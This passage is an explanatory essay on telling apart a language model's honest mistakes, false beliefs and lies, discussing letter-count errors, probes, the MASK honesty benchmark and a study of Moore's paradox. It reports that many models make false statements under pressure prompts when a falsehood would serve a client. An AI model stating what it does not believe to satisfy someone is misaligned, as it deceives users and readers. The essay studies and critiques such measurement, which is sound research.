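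"Slip" covers two kinds of error. If you mean to say "Thursday" but say "Wednesday", you never believed it was Wednesday. If you glance at a word and miscount its letters, you believe the wrong number, at least briefly. A model that computes three but prints "two" would have made the first kind of error, and a model that answers before working out the letters is closer to the second.

Millière and Buckner use an example from grammar to show how to tell whether an error comes from a false representation or a later fault in processing. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers first use a probe to check whether the model's hidden state marks the subject as plural. If it does, they change only that mark to singular. If the verb then comes out right, the model had probably misrepresented the subject. Similarly, if a model answers "two" when a word contains three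 of a letter, a hidden state that carried "two" and controlled the answer would suggest a false representation, while one that carried "three" would suggest a later fault.

### Why a stored right answer doesn't make a lie

If researchers found the number three inside a model that was answering "two", people might accuse it of lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made with the intention that someone accept it as true. By this definition, a model that believes there are two r's and says so is honest but wrong. If it said "three" to mislead someone while still believing there were two, it would be lying, even though its answer was correct.

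A count that a probe can read may not be a belief, since the probe may do some of the counting. Even a real belief makes a contrary answer a lie only if the speaker is using that belief at the time. In Elga and Rayo's example, Jack isn't lying if he says he has no idea who lives in 23-H, even though he has the name stored in memory. A model that has the right count in its middle layers but doesn't use it in choosing an answer is in much the same position.

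Lying also requires an aim to mislead. Someone who knows the answer but misspeaks has no such aim, and neither does an actor delivering a false line. The best evidence that a model had such an aim would be false answers that it gave only when there was something to gain from them. If a model answered "three" in ordinary conversations but "two" whenever its instructions said that a client wanted to hear "two", tokenization would be a poor explanation of the wrong answer.

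### The MASK benchmark

MASK tests for this pattern. Ren and colleagues wrote 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. For each, they gave a model a "pressure prompt", a realistic situation in which a false statement would serve some purpose. They then asked about the same fact three times without pressure to find out what the model believed. When the claim was simply true or false, they added two indirect questions. If the answers were inconsistent, they recorded that the model had no belief. Another language model converted all the replies into definite answers, which a program compared.

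The MASK benchmark separates honesty from accuracy. Accuracy is whether the model's belief matches the facts, and honesty is whether its statement under pressure matches its belief. Among the ten models in the main results, the share of examples counted as lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. None of the ten was explicitly honest more than 46% of the time. In cases counted as neither lies nor honest, the models evaded the question or had no consistent belief.

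Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). The models all date from early 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current ones. The distinction between accuracy and honesty still matters, because a test that only counts correct answers would have ranked the models trained with more computing power as more honest.

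Ren and colleagues chose situations in which someone could plausibly use the text to deceive, rather than checking for an intention to mislead in each case. In some examples the model misleads its own user, but in others it writes something for the user to publish, such as a press statement. A ghostwriter who drafts a false press statement has helped with a deception, but the client is the one asserting it. "Produces false statements on request" would be a safer description of those cases than "lies".

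Fragmentation is also a problem for the method, which treats a model's answers to neutral questions as its beliefs and assumes that the same beliefs are available under pressure. If the line-up were the neutral question and the police sketch the pressured one, the method would count Elga and Rayo's witness as a liar, although she is sincere both times.

With letter counts, the method could even mistake a correction for a lie. Suppose a model answers "two" to all three neutral questions. It then gets a pressure prompt to write an advertisement that spells out "strawberry" letter by letter and gives the number of r's. Once the letters are written out, the model answers "three". This counts as a lie because it differs from the recorded belief, although the model has only corrected its mistake. The indirect questions would help if one of them required spelling the word, but the model's answers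 would then be inconsistent and would be recorded as "no belief". An access table would be more informative because it would show which count was available in which situation.

This is a smaller problem for the facts in MASK, most of which don't depend on spelling. Ren and colleagues also avoided prompts that might change a model's beliefs, such as ones that mention new evidence. They report that models often acknowledged having lied when asked afterwards, which suggests the models could access the truth soon after the false statement, though the question itself may have elicited it.

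A matched control would help more. Researchers could remove the incentive but keep the task, format and length the same. If a model made false statements in 40% of the pressured cases and 15% of the matched ones, the incentive would account for about 25 percentage points, and the other 15 would need another explanation.

### Moore's paradox

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that when you assert something, you present yourself as believing it, and the second half denies that belief. A model that understands assertion should judge such sentences odd because of what the speaker does in asserting them.

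In October 2026, Zheng, Cao and colleagues tested this with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families (*Assertion and Belief*, 2026). They turned 200 simple claims into Moorean sentences, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and attributed them to a fictional speaker, Robin. Overall, the models judged these sentences more sensible than outright contradictions but less sensible than ordinary sentences, as people do.

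The judgments depended on more than the wording. In another version, Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and then adds that she doesn't believe it. This is no longer absurd, because reading a sentence aloud isn't the same as asserting it. The models' acceptance rose by 53 percentage points on average when they reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't. Acceptance changed much less for a Moorean sentence that wasn't on the worksheet.

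The researchers then had the models act as "speakers" and rate how likely Robin was to make various statements in each of 12 situations. As "listeners", the models were told what she had said and rated how likely each situation was. A listener who reasons about the speaker should consider only situations in which the speaker might have made that statement.

In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't believe it. Nearly all the models answered that she might say the skywalk isn't safe, which fits the rule that people assert what they believe. Most also ruled out her saying "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is". Yet when told that she had said this, most of the same models accepted the skywalk situation as a possible explanation. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting were consistent across all the situations, and inconsistencies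 were more common with reasoning. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in their written reasoning more than 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and weren't working out what Robin must believe.

The evidence for a belief rule is weaker than it seems, because the models rated what Robin was likely to say rather than what she was entitled to say. A frightened visitor probably would say that the skywalk is unsafe, whatever rule governs assertion. The mismatch could also arise simply because someone who hears an odd remark has to explain it somehow, and a frightened visitor may be one of the better guesses even if such visitors almost never talk that way.

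The study concerns a fictional person's statements, not the models' own. A model that can explain why Robin shouldn't assert what she doesn't believe may still spell "strawberry" correctly and then say it has two r's. To find out whether the model follows that rule itself, researchers would have to compare its answers with separate evidence of what it believes.

### Wording that fits the evidence

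A description of a model's performance should name the condition under which the model succeeded or failed, unless the result holds across many conditions. The table lists suggested wording for some common findings.

| Finding | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model answers "three" to the famous question | "Answers correctly when asked in this way" | "Can count letters" |
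| It answers "three" only after spelling the word | "Can work out the count by spelling the word" | "Knew the count all along" |
| It spells the word reliably but answers "two" at once | "Knows the spelling, but miscounts when it answers immediately" | "Doesn't know how to spell the word" |
| It answers "two" however people ask, and relies on "two" in other tasks | "Believes that there are two" | "Knows that there are two" |
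| A probe reads "three" while the model answers "two" | "The right count can be read from its hidden states" | "Knows the answer and is hiding it" |
| It gives a false answer under pressure but not in neutral questions | "Gives false answers under pressure" | "Lies", without evidence that the truth was available at the time and that it aimed to mislead |
| It explains correctly when people may assert something | "Can state a rule for assertion" | "Asserts only what it believes" |

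Someone who thinks language models don't know or believe anything could replace "knows" and "believes" in the middle column with "reliably produces" or "consistently answers" without changing the predictions.

"Asserts" is easiest to justify when a person or an organisation has adopted the model's words. Green and Michel discuss a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and stands behind every fine the system issues. Similarly, if a publisher prints a model's wrong letter count in a spelling book, the publisher has asserted it and owes readers a correction, whether or not the model asserted anything.
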